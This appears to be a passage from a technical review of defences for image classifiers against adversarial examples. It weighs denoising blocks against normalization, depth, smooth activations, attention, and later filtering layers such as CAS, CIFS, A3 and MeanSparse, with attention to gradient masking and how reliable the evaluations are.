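*PatchAttack* (2020) pastes small patches of texture onto the image and, unlike attacks bounded by ε, can change those pixels by any amount. Its untargeted versions succeeded against the ResNet-152 with denoising blocks. Neither the blocks nor the adversarial training was designed for such changes, so this is a limit of the whole approach rather than of the filters in particular.

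Of these outside tests, only Qin and colleagues' comparison at ε = 4 trained new networks with and without the blocks. The rest reused the weights that Xie and colleagues released, which came from one training run for each design. If the released network with blocks came from a lucky run, or the plain one from an unlucky run, every test of that pair would be biased in favor of the blocks.

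## How much do depth, normalization, activations and attention add without the block?

In 2019, Xie and Yuille reported that a change to batch normalization raised the plain ResNet-152's accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 42.2% with no extra computation. The four denoising blocks had raised the same baseline by 3.4 points. The two gains are directly comparable because Xie and Yuille used the 2018 paper's code, training recipe and attack. Later studies at ε = 4 found much larger gains from smoother activation functions and better training recipes.

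### Batch statistics

During training, batch normalization standardizes each channel using the mean and variance of the current batch. At test time there may be only one image, so the network uses running averages of both, collected during training. By the end of ordinary training, the batch statistics are usually close to the running averages, so the switch does little harm.

Xie and Yuille checked whether this also holds in adversarial training. They compared the running averages for 20 random channels of one residual block in res3 with the statistics of two batches. The means agreed, but on some channels the variances did not. If a channel's running variance were 20% below its batch variance, for example, its standardized activations would be about 12% larger in testing than in training, and the later layers would receive inputs on a scale they were not trained on.

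To address this, they used the running averages during the last 10 of the 110 training epochs, so that the weights could adapt to the normalization used in testing. They tried this with three ways of mixing clean and adversarial images and four lengths of training attack. Accuracy under PGD-2000 rose in all 12 cases, by 1.3 to 3.3 points. With adversarial images only, the gain ranged from 1.8 to 3.0 points, and the headline figure is the largest of these. The gain is still more certain than that of the denoising blocks, because it was repeated across 12 settings and the blocks were tested in far fewer training runs.

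The table compares the two changes with the deeper networks discussed below. All figures are percentages at ε = 16 with random targets. "Fixed" means the network used running averages in the last ten epochs.

| Network | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| ResNet-152, four denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 45.5 | 42.6 |
| ResNet-152, fixed | 62.1 | 52.4 | 43.9 | 42.2 |
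| ResNet-200, fixed | 63.5 | 53.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 |
| ResNet-338, fixed | 65.4 | 55.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-518, fixed | 66.7 | 56.7 | 48.1 | 46.2 |
| ResNet-638, fixed | 67.2 | 57.2 | 48.7 | 46.7 |

The normalization change and the blocks end up within half a point of each other under a 2000-step attack. The blocks raised accuracy by about three points everywhere, including on clean images. The normalization change didn't help on clean images or under a ten-step attack, and its benefit appeared only as the attack grew longer. Because these patterns differ so much, combining the two changes might add their gains together. Nobody has shown this, because none of the networks in Xie and Yuille's tables contains a denoising block.

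The gap at 2000 steps is also small enough for a different batch size to reverse it.

Normalization matters far more when the training batches also contain clean images. Adding them had cut accuracy under PGD-2000 to 20.9%. Xie and Yuille confirmed that batch normalization was responsible by replacing it with group normalization, which standardizes groups of channels within each image rather than across the batch. Accuracy under PGD-2000 was then 39.0% with the same mixture of images. Clean accuracy was 67.5%, 5.2 points higher than for the plain network trained on adversarial images alone and 2.2 points higher than for the network with denoising blocks. Keeping batch normalization but using separate statistics for clean and adversarial images worked almost as well under attack, at 38.3%. The problem seems to be specific to large perturbations, since Xie and Yuille did not find it at ε =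 8.

### Depth

Xie and Yuille suspected that ResNet-152 was still too small for adversarial training, because adversarial images vary in more complicated ways than clean ones and so require more capacity to fit. As they expected, extra layers helped adversarial training more than ordinary training. Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-338 added 2.4 points of accuracy under PGD-2000 with adversarial training, but only 0.5 points of clean accuracy when both networks trained on clean images. The gains continued up to ResNet-638, the deepest network they tried, which was 4.5 points more accurate than ResNet-152 under attack. It was also more accurate on clean images, by 5.1 points according to their table and 6.1 according to their text.

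Going from ResNet-152 to ResNet-200 adds 1.6 points, barely more than the 1.4-point spread between batch sizes. But a steady rise across five depths is much harder to attribute to chance.

For a fixed computing budget, adding denoising blocks may be a better choice than doubling the depth, at least against this attack. ResNet-338 has 62 more residual blocks than ResNet-152. With the same normalization, they raised accuracy by 3.3 points on clean images, 3.1 under PGD-10 and 2.4 under PGD-2000. Four denoising blocks raised it by 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 points, respectively.

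Xie and Yuille tested everything against attacks with random targets, as the 2018 paper had done. Their gains may therefore shrink or vanish under stronger untargeted attacks, as the gain from the blocks did.

### Smooth activation functions

The activation function turned out to matter more than depth, at least at ε = 4. (Scores at this limit cannot be compared with those in the table above.)

The slope of ReLU, the usual activation function in residual networks, jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that this jump hurts adversarial training in particular, because such training uses gradients both to build the adversarial images and to update the weights. Its first author, Cihang Xie, had also led the work on denoising blocks.

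To find out which use suffers, they kept ReLU in the forward pass of a ResNet-50 and replaced only its slope in the backward pass. The replacement came from a smooth curve that stays close to ReLU, parametric softplus:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1 + e^{\alpha x}), \qquad f'(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha x}}$$

with α = 10, so the slope rises quickly but continuously from 0 to 1. They then tried networks with smooth functions in both passes. Every network trained for 100 epochs on one-step attacks, and the test was PGD-200, apparently untargeted.

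| ResNet-50, ε = 4 | Clean | PGD-200 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| ReLU, smooth slope for the training attack only | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| ReLU, smooth slope for weight updates only | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| ReLU, smooth slope for both | 68.9 | 36.9 |
| SmoothReLU throughout | 69.4 | 40.3 |
| SiLU throughout | 69.7 | 42.3 |

Better gradients helped in both uses, and the combined gain was almost the sum of the separate gains. Using parametric softplus in the forward pass as well raised accuracy to 38.7%. The best function was SiLU, x multiplied by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), which gained 9.3 points over ReLU with no loss of clean accuracy.

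Unlike ReLU, SiLU also gives small negative outputs for negative inputs, so Xie, Tan and colleagues designed SmoothReLU, which is zero for negative inputs like ReLU but has a continuous slope. It kept most of the gain. They also tested ELU, which is smooth when its parameter is 1 but has a jump in slope that grows as the parameter rises. Robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points as the parameter went from 1 to 2. A version of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost at most half a point.

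Extra training with ReLU did not make up the difference. Using two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8.

A smooth network also gives the attacker better gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained ResNet-50s in nearly the same way with ReLU and with GELU, another smooth function. Under AutoAttack, a stricter check, ReLU reached 26.4% accuracy and GELU 35.5%, a slightly wider gap than the eight points they measured with PGD-100.

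The gains from greater depth and a smooth activation function partly overlap. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised ResNet-50's robustness by 9.3 points to 42.3%, while tripling the depth to ResNet-152 and keeping ReLU raised it by 6.4 points to 39.4%. Doing both added 13.0 points, less than the sum of 15.7. The denoising blocks may likewise add less to a network that already has a smooth activation function. Qin and colleagues probably used one in their retrained ImageNet networks, where the blocks gave no measurable gain.

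The evidence from smaller datasets is much less favourable. On CIFAR-10, Xie, Tan and colleagues themselves found that three smooth functions helped, by 0.7 to 2.3 points under AutoAttack, while SiLU and ELU did worse than ReLU. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) did find a gain for SiLU on CIFAR-10, of about one point, but the ranking of the other functions changed when the training set grew, and it calls ReLU a good choice overall. According to *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), ReLU beats smooth functions in most cases under basic adversarial training once the weight decay suits the network, and SiLU pulls ahead only with more advanced training methods. (Weight decay is a penalty on large weights.)

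These results don't contradict the large ImageNet gain, but they suggest that it depends on the training recipe. The gain came from training with a single attack step, where a poor gradient should do the most harm. It is unclear how much of the gain would remain under the 30-step training of the 2018 paper.

### Attention or convolution

The best denoising block, the Gaussian non-local one, is a form of self-attention added to a convolutional network in four places. Transformers use self-attention as their main operation. If attention itself made networks robust, transformers should be more robust than convolutional networks of the same size after the same adversarial training.

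Bai and colleagues found that the activation function accounted for the whole robustness gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer with slightly fewer parameters (22 million against 25 million). After 100 epochs of one-step adversarial training at ε = 4, DeiT-S reached 35.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, nine points more than the ResNet. DeiT-S uses GELU, and when the ResNet used it too, its accuracy rose to 35.51%.

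This comparison is not perfectly matched. The two networks had the same training attack and number of epochs, but each kept its own optimizer and image augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images), because DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under PGD-100 with the ResNet's recipe and the ResNet's training collapsed with the transformer's optimizer.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*. They trained a ViT-S, a standard vision transformer that cuts the image into 16×16-pixel patches and in which every patch attends to every other. They also trained an isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has the same general layout and nearly the same size but uses convolutions instead of attention. A third network, ConvNeXt-T, is a modernized ResNet whose grid shrinks from stage to stage. The table gives accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at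 ε = 4, on 5000 images. Each row keeps the changes of the rows above it.

| Training | ViT-S (attention) | Isotropic ConvNeXt-S (convolution) | ConvNeXt-T (convolution, in stages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From random weights, 50 epochs | 31.8 | 31.7 | 37.1 |
| Starting from a network trained on clean images | 39.1 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| Heavy augmentation | 39.2 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| 300 epochs | 44.0 | 44.2 | 48.6 |
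| Convolutional stem | 48.1 | 45.9 | 49.5 |

In the first four rows, attention and convolution are within a point of each other. In the last row, a few small convolutions replace the step that cuts the image into patches, and the transformer gains about twice as much from this as its convolutional counterpart. The transformer's resulting lead of 2.2 points is just outside the sampling margin of about 2.0, with one training run per network. Attention may therefore help a little when it works on features that convolutions have already extracted, as it does in the denoising block. The comparison is loose, however, because the transformer replaces convolutions with attention, while the block adds attention to a complete network.

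Both still scored lower than the staged ConvNeXt-T, which has no attention. Among larger networks with the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% and ViT-B 54.7%.

The columns differ far less than the rows. The training changes alone, without the new stem, raised ConvNeXt-T by 11.5 points. Singh and colleagues could use heavy augmentation only because they started from a network trained on clean images, since ConvNeXt training with it failed from random weights.

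*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) found a similar dependence on training. Adding four common training techniques raised the accuracy of Swin-S under AutoAttack from 48.7% to 55.6%. Swin-S is a transformer that works in stages, like ConvNeXt, and computes attention within small windows, unlike ViT. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, contributed 5.2 points of the 6.9-point gain. Starting a ViT-B from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, lowered its accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

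Liu and colleagues used the same recipe for both families, and Swin scored 0.5 to 2.2 points higher than ConvNeXt at each of three sizes. They tested on only 1000 images, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Singh and colleagues retested the middle-sized pair on their 5000 images and found a lead of 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that modern design features shared by both families, such as larger kernels and fewer normalization layers, matter most. ViT-B, whose attention covers the whole image like that of the non-local block, scored about seven points lower than both.

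Rankings also change with the training recipe. *Robust Principles* (2023) used a fast form of adversarial training, and Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T did relatively poorly under it. Convolutional networks redesigned using the paper's rules were 4 to 9 points more robust than the usual convolutional networks and transformers trained the same way.

Transformers have a clearer advantage against attacks they did not train on. Under a limit on the total (ℓ<sub>2</sub>) change over all pixels, instead of the largest change to any one pixel, Singh and colleagues' ViT-B kept 56.3% accuracy and their ConvNeXt-B kept 49.1%. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) reports the same pattern, with convolutional networks ahead under the per-pixel limit and most transformers ahead under limits on the total. The paper suggests that convolutional networks overfit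 to the training attack. Attention may add robustness that the per-pixel tests of the denoising block could not measure.

### Where ImageNet scores stand

Robust accuracy at ε = 4 has risen considerably since the first outside tests of the block, so the first three rows of the table are out of date.

| Year | Network | Clean | Under attack | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ResNet-152, local linearity regularization | 72.7 | 47.0 | Untargeted, 20 restarts, 1000 images |
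| 2020 | EfficientNet-L1, SiLU | 82.2 | 58.6 | PGD-200, validation set |
| 2023 | ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 76.9 | 57.3 | AutoAttack, 5000 images |
| 2023 | Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | AutoAttack, 1000 images |

The tests also grew stricter, so the rows are not fully comparable. The 58.6% for EfficientNet-L1, a very large convolutional network, would probably be lower under AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 with GELU by almost five points more than PGD-100 did. Enlarging the test images to 256×256 pixels added 1.2 points to the ConvNeXt-B figure.

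The 62.3% comes from Liu and colleagues, whose best convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L, reached 60.1%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) still used both networks as strong reference models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, and confirmed their scores on the same images. They also drew on the 24 highest ImageNet entries on the RobustBench leaderboard. Seven of those were Liu and colleagues' networks or close relatives, and the top entries included versions of MeanSparse, a later filter for the features of trained networks. Their copy of the leaderboard dates from February 2025, so a newer network may have taken the lead since.

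Swin-L, ConvNeXt-L and the strongest networks in the comparisons by Singh and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues all lack denoising blocks. Researchers who continued to look for better architectures after 2018 changed the basic layers, the stem and the activation function instead of inserting filters between stages. *Smooth Adversarial Training* mentions denoising blocks only in passing, together with deeper and wider networks, as a way to gain robustness by adding capacity.

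Liu and colleagues' benchmark includes the released ResNet-152 with denoising blocks. At ε = 4 it kept 41.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.7% for a plain ResNet-152 that they trained themselves. This isn't a fair test of the blocks, because the network with blocks was trained at ε = 16 and the plain one at ε = 4, and at ε = 8 the network with blocks did better. Under PGD-100 the two were less than a point apart, at 48.8% and 49.6%, but AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the network with blocks by another 7.8 points and that of the plain one by only 2.9. PGD may therefore overstate the robustness of the network with blocks, although the difference in training could produce the same pattern.

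## Do later feature-filtering layers beat plain adversarial training?

After 2018, researchers proposed many more layers that suppress or clean activations inside adversarially trained networks, usually reporting gains of a few points under PGD. Stronger attacks have removed much of that gain. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such layers under AutoAttack. The two oldest, CAS and CIFS, did worse than no layer. Four others gained between 0.1 and 1.3 points on average, and the paper's own layer gained 2.3. A different kind of filter, MeanSparse, added 2.6 points to a leading ImageNet network in 2024, but it masks gradients.

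Most of this work used CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and small networks such as the 18-layer ResNet-18.

### Suppressing whole channels

Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS) compares channels, whereas the filters in the 2018 block compare positions in the feature map. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) counted how often images of one CIFAR-10 class activated each of the 512 channels near the end of a ResNet-18. Adversarial images activated the channels more evenly than clean images did, including many channels that clean images rarely activated. Adversarial training narrowed this difference, but some of the rarely used channels stayed active.

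CAS tries to turn those channels down. It first averages each channel over all positions. An auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer with weights M, then predicts the image's class from these averages. Finally, CAS multiplies each channel by the weight that this classifier gives it for one class c:

$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,c}\, f_k$$

Here f<sub>k</sub> is channel k of the feature map, and c is the true class during training and the auxiliary classifier's predicted class during testing. The network and the auxiliary classifier train together on adversarial images. The layer worked best after the last of ResNet-18's four stages.

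With CAS, accuracy rose from 46.5% to 48.9% under PGD-20 and from 84.3% to 86.8% on clean images. As a control, Bai, Zeng and colleagues kept the auxiliary classifier but left out the multiplication. Accuracy under PGD-20 then fell to 44.2%, which suggests that the suppression itself helped.

Some of the other gains were implausibly large. A gradient-free attack that repeatedly queries the network left the plain network with 45.1% accuracy and the CAS network with 83.3%, almost its clean accuracy. Bai, Zeng and colleagues attributed this to CAS widening the margins between classes. Another explanation is that these attacks targeted the wrong part of the network. The predicted class c changes in discrete jumps, so no gradient passes through its selection. An attacker who follows only the final loss therefore gets no signal that fooling the auxiliary classifier would replace the true class's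 weights with those of a wrong class.

Bai, Zeng and colleagues knew about part of this problem, so their white-box attacks used the final and auxiliary losses together. In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also let the attacker choose the weight of the auxiliary loss. Their network had two auxiliary classifiers, and the table shows its accuracy under PGD-20.

| Weight on the auxiliary loss | Accuracy with CAS (%) |
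|---|---|
| 0 (final loss only) | 88.5 |
| 0.1 | 61.4 |
| 2 | 49.8 |
| 100 | 47.0 |
| First auxiliary classifier only | 45.3 |

The plain network scored 46.6%, so CAS went from a gain to a 1.3-point loss once the attack focused on the right target. In the first row, the network scored slightly higher on the "attacked" images than the 86.7% it scored on clean ones.

The two papers don't fully agree. Bai, Zeng and colleagues had also attacked the auxiliary classifier by itself and found it 1.5 points more robust than the plain network. Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing layer, and they used CAS in two places although its inventors had found that one worked better. But Gonçalves and colleagues also found CAS less robust than the plain network under AutoAttack.

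An attack adapted to one filtering layer may not work against another. Bai, Zeng and colleagues tested k-winners-take-all, an older method that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its accuracy fell from 50.7% under PGD-20 to 16.7% under a version of PGD that averages gradients. CAS had 53.2% accuracy under the gradient-averaging attack, higher than under PGD-20, because averaging gradients does not counter its auxiliary classifier.

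### CIFS and the choice of training epoch

Yan and colleagues kept the idea of scaling channels but changed how the layer chooses the factors. Their layer, CIFS, sits in the last two residual blocks and trains with the rest of the network. A small probe network first predicts class logits p from the features z. CIFS then measures how much the two highest logits would rise if every activation in channel k rose slightly:

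$$g_k = \frac{\partial\,(p_{(1)} + p_{(2)})}{\partial z_k}$$

A softmax turns these values into factors, which multiply the channels:

$$\tilde z_k = m_k z_k, \qquad m_k = \frac{e^{g_k}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

Using the probe's top two classes instead of only the top one makes the CIFS layer harder to mislead. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the true class first on 46.6% of images and in the top two on 71.7%. When CIFS used only the top class, an attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network.

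Yan and colleagues again let the attacker choose the weighting. CIFS still raised ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-100 by 4.0 points, but this figure compares the networks at the end of training. Adversarially trained networks often overfit on CIFAR-10. The plain ResNet-18 was most robust around epoch 75 of 120. After that, its training loss kept falling while its robust accuracy on test images dropped. Comparing each network at its best epoch gives a different result:

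| Network | Epoch | Plain (%) | CIFS (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Last | 44.7 | 48.7 | +4.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Best | 49.5 | 49.8 | +0.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Last | 47.1 | 51.5 | +4.4 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Best | 54.2 | 52.0 | −2.1 |

(A WideResNet is a ResNet with more channels per layer.) CIFS reduces overfitting, but so does saving the network before overfitting starts, which requires no new layer. Yan and colleagues consider comparing networks at the last epoch more reasonable. That would be fair if nobody could tell when to stop training, but a set of held-out images is enough to find a good stopping point.

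They also ran two of AutoAttack's four attacks on 2000 images, using the models from the last epoch. CIFS led the plain ResNet-18 by 2.2 points, which is within the sampling margin of about 3.1 points for comparing two accuracies on that many images.

### Recalibrating features instead of removing them

In *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argued that layers like these discard too much, because activations that mislead the network under attack still contain useful cues. Their layer, FSR, separates the feature map into activations that support the correct prediction and those that cause mistakes. A small additional network then adjusts the second group instead of deleting it.

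Kim and colleagues report gains of up to 8.57%, but typical gains are much smaller. They tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack they ran. By this measure, adding FSR to ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy by 0.5 points. Adding it to TRADES, a variant that also penalizes differences between the predictions for clean and adversarial images, raised accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.6 points.

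Other layers separate features by spatial frequency. Low frequencies carry broad patterns and high frequencies carry fine detail. Many researchers believe adversarial perturbations do most of their damage in the high frequencies. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (2023) found that high-frequency components build up within each stage of a ResNet-18 and peak at the stage's last layer. The paper therefore places its filter, FPCM, near the end of each stage, almost exactly where the 2018 design puts its denoising blocks.

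*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) starts from the same observation but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Adversarial training already pushes networks towards low frequencies, so filtering out more detail could remove information they need. Its layer passes the high-frequency part of the features through three convolutions and adds the result back to the low-frequency part:

$$\hat f = \hat f_{HF} + f_{LF}$$

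*Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) argues for scaling each activation by its own factor instead of using one factor for a whole channel.

### Seven layers in one test

Gonçalves and colleagues ran the broadest test of these ideas, covering 18 combinations of network, dataset and training method. The networks were ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The training methods were ordinary adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, a variant that emphasizes misclassified images. They used each layer's official code and recommended settings.

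The first two columns of figures show the change in accuracy, in points, for ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The last two cover all 18 settings.

| Layer | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Average change, AutoAttack | Settings with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | +0.9 | −0.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| CIFS | +2.2 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| FSR | +2.3 | +1.6 | +0.2 | 14 |
| FPCM | +0.8 | +1.9 | +0.5 | 12 |
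| FTA2C | +2.9 | +1.1 | +0.1 | 11 |
| EMFF | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.3 | 17 |
| A3 | +9.5 | +3.0 | +2.3 | 18 |

FTA2C extends FSR by aligning the features of clean and adversarial images. EMFF estimates feature uncertainty at several layers and uses the estimates to refine the features.

All seven layers beat plain adversarial training under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS do worse than plain adversarial training, and A3's gain shrinks by two thirds. The losses for CAS and CIFS are small, but they appear in every setting, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, a single difference between two accuracies near 45% has a sampling margin of about 1.4 points, so the individual results for FSR, FPCM and FTA2C are hard to interpret. Their average differences from plain adversarial training are close to zero.

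EMFF's gain is perhaps the most credible in the table, because the group that measured it was promoting a different layer. The comparison has no control like the null block, so it doesn't show why EMFF helps. Extra parameters alone don't seem to be enough, since FTA2C adds 10.7 million to ResNet-18's 11.2 million and gains almost nothing on average.

### Most of A3's gain comes from training

A3, the layer designed by Gonçalves and colleagues, scales channels up or down. It sits after the last stage of a ResNet-18 and works as follows:

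1. It averages each channel over all positions, and a learned matrix turns the averages into a mask m, with a value close to 0 or 1 for each channel.
2. It adds up the absolute activations in each channel to get a<sub>k</sub>.
3. It computes the factor

$$f = \frac{\ln\big(1 + \sum_k m_k a_k\big)}{\ln\big(1 + \sum_k a_k\big)}$$

4. It multiplies the channels that the mask has selected by 1 − f, and the others by f.

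If the activations add up to 1000 and the selected channels account for half of that, f is about 0.90, so the selected channels keep 10% of their strength and the others keep 90%.

During training, A3 also computes an amplified version of the features, in which the selected channels grow instead of shrinking. One extra loss penalizes the network when the weakened features give a worse prediction than the amplified ones. A second loss pushes the logits from the two versions apart and pulls the logits of clean and adversarial images together.

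Gonçalves and colleagues also switched the layer off in a trained network, which separates the filter's effect from the effect of training with it. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.0 | 49.1 | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| Trained with A3, layer off | 85.1 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |
| Trained with A3, layer on | 84.4 | 58.7 | 57.0 | 47.3 |

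Switching the layer on adds 7.1 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under AutoAttack. The other 2.4 points of the AutoAttack gain remain when the layer is off, so they must come from what the network learned during training, probably because of the extra losses. Without the loss that compares the two predictions, the network scored 45.4% under AutoAttack, only 1.1 points above plain adversarial training.

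Across eight versions of the formula for f, accuracy likewise varied more under PGD-20 (51.5% to 58.7%) than under AutoAttack (46.1% to 47.3%). A filter that removed adversarial noise should help against both attacks. This one seems mostly to make PGD less effective, perhaps because its nearly all-or-nothing mask passes little gradient. The remaining three-point gain for the whole method may well be real, but nobody outside the group has confirmed it yet.

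### What CIFAR-10 can say about ImageNet

These studies give no direct evidence about the 2018 block. Yan and colleagues and Gonçalves and colleagues describe it as earlier work but do not retrain it, and Bai, Zeng and colleagues leave it out of their main experiments. The closest matched-recipe comparison for the block is still the pair of ImageNet networks that Qin and colleagues trained.

Even results from a block retrained on CIFAR-10 would be weak evidence about ImageNet. CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, and the last feature map of the usual ResNet-18 is only 4×4, so a non-local filter there averages over 16 positions, compared with 3,136 at res2 in the ImageNet networks. CIFAR-10 also has only 50,000 training images, about a twenty-fifth as many as ImageNet, so overfitting is probably a bigger problem. A layer like CIFS, which helps mainly by reducing overfitting, would then help less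 on ImageNet.

Gains can also be larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, as they were for smooth activation functions. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, A3 gained 1.8 points on average, compared with 2.5 on the two CIFAR datasets. But plain adversarial training had less than 20% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny ImageNet, so A3's relative gain was larger there than on CIFAR-10.

The failure of CAS is more likely to carry over to other datasets than any of the gains. CAS is weak because it lets an auxiliary classifier choose the channel weights, which an attacker could exploit on any dataset.

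### MeanSparse

MeanSparse has the best results on ImageNet itself. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add it to a network after adversarial training and leave the weights unchanged. They run the training images through the network once to find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel. The layer then goes in front of the activation functions and replaces every value close to the channel's mean with the mean itself:

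$$a_{\text{out}} = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a - \mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, then with α = 0.2 every value from 1.8 to 2.2 becomes 2, and a value of 5 passes through unchanged. This is almost the reverse of a median filter, which removes unusual values and keeps typical ones. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can still exploit them.

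MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack accuracy of Liu and colleagues' Swin-L from 59.56% to 62.12% and barely changed its clean accuracy (78.92% to 78.86%). The ImageNet accuracies are all multiples of 0.02 points, which suggests 5000 test images. If so, the sampling margin is about 1.9 points, smaller than the 2.56-point gain. Both versions have the same weights, so differences between training runs cannot explain the gain. MeanSparse also added 1.6 points to the strongest CIFAR-10 network of the time and 2.1 points to the strongest CIFAR-100 network.

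Setting the threshold too high can ruin a network's accuracy. The next table gives accuracy in percent for two other ImageNet networks under AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD. RaWideResNet is one of the redesigned convolutional networks from *Robust Principles*.

| α | ConvNeXt-L, clean | ConvNeXt-L, attacked | RaWideResNet, clean | RaWideResNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 78.0 | 60.3 | 73.6 | 52.2 |
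| 0.20 | 78.0 | 60.9 | 73.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.35 | 77.7 | 61.5 | 71.7 | 52.9 |
| 0.50 | 76.9 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 43.1 |

Amini and colleagues pick the α that gives the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy. For ImageNet they show only test results, so they may have chosen α on the same images, which would inflate the reported gain slightly.

Gradient masking is a bigger concern. The layer's output is constant for inputs between μ − ασ and μ + ασ, so its gradient there is zero. The paper acknowledges that this masks gradients and might explain the gain under white-box attack. It responds with two tests, both using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

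In the first test, Amini and colleagues used Square Attack, which needs no gradients. With α = 0.2, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.3%, a larger gain than the 1.3 points they measured with gradient-based attacks. This is evidence that the layer does more than hide gradients. It isn't conclusive, because a random search also relies on changes in the loss, and a layer that cancels small changes gives the search less information.

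In the second test, the attacker knew where the layers were. To avoid wasting effort on values the layers would cancel, the attack penalized changes to any value that started close to its channel's mean. Accuracy was 53.6%, which was 0.3 points lower than under ordinary PGD-50 but still 2.0 points above the original network's 51.6%.

This adapted attack still computes the classification gradient through the flat part of the layer. Attackers usually get around such a layer by computing gradients as if it passed its input through unchanged. They could also build adversarial images on the original network, which has the same weights but no masking, and test them on the version with MeanSparse. The paper's ten additional experiments include neither attack. Both would take little compute, and until someone runs them, the 2.6 points on ImageNet are best read as an upper limit on what the layer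 adds.

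## Does the block remove noise, add capacity or weaken the attack?

The 3.4-point gain that Xie and colleagues measured in 2018 has three possible explanations. The filters may remove the noise that an attack causes in the feature maps, as intended. The blocks may give the network extra capacity, which adversarial training can use. Or the blocks may make PGD worse at finding adversarial images that still exist (gradient masking). The evidence fits extra capacity best and makes strong gradient masking unlikely. Nobody seems to have run the measurements that would test noise removal directly.

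### What each explanation predicts

If the filters remove noise, an attack should disturb the feature maps less after a block than before it, and less than it disturbs those at the same depth in a plain network. The blocks should also help mainly on adversarial images, because clean images have no adversarial noise to remove.

Extra capacity should also help on clean images if the training task requires more capacity than the plain network has. In that case, other ways of enlarging the network should have a similar effect.

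If the blocks only weaken the attack, the gain should shrink as the attacker takes more steps or uses a better loss. It should disappear for adversarial images made using other networks, since the gradients used to make them never pass through the blocks.

More than one explanation can be true. For example, if the block removes noise from the feature maps during training, the later layers have an easier task, and the result would look much like added capacity.

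### Before and after the filter

The most direct evidence that the block removes noise is a second set of pictures. Xie and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with Gaussian non-local blocks and showed some of its res3 feature maps for adversarial images, just before and just after the filter. Much of the scattered activation disappears, and what remains lies mostly on meaningful parts of the image.

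The pictures are weaker evidence of denoising than they seem, because almost any smoothing filter makes a speckled map look cleaner. Without the matching maps for clean images, we can't tell how much signal the filter removed along with the noise. The pictures also show the filter's output y, but the next layer receives x + Wy, which still contains the noisy map x.

Xie and colleagues gave no figures for noise because adding a block changes the scale of all the features. Dividing by the size of the clean features gets around part of this problem. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, the paper on the 2017 competition winner, does this for the features f<sub>l</sub> at each layer l:

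$$E_l(x_p, x) = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

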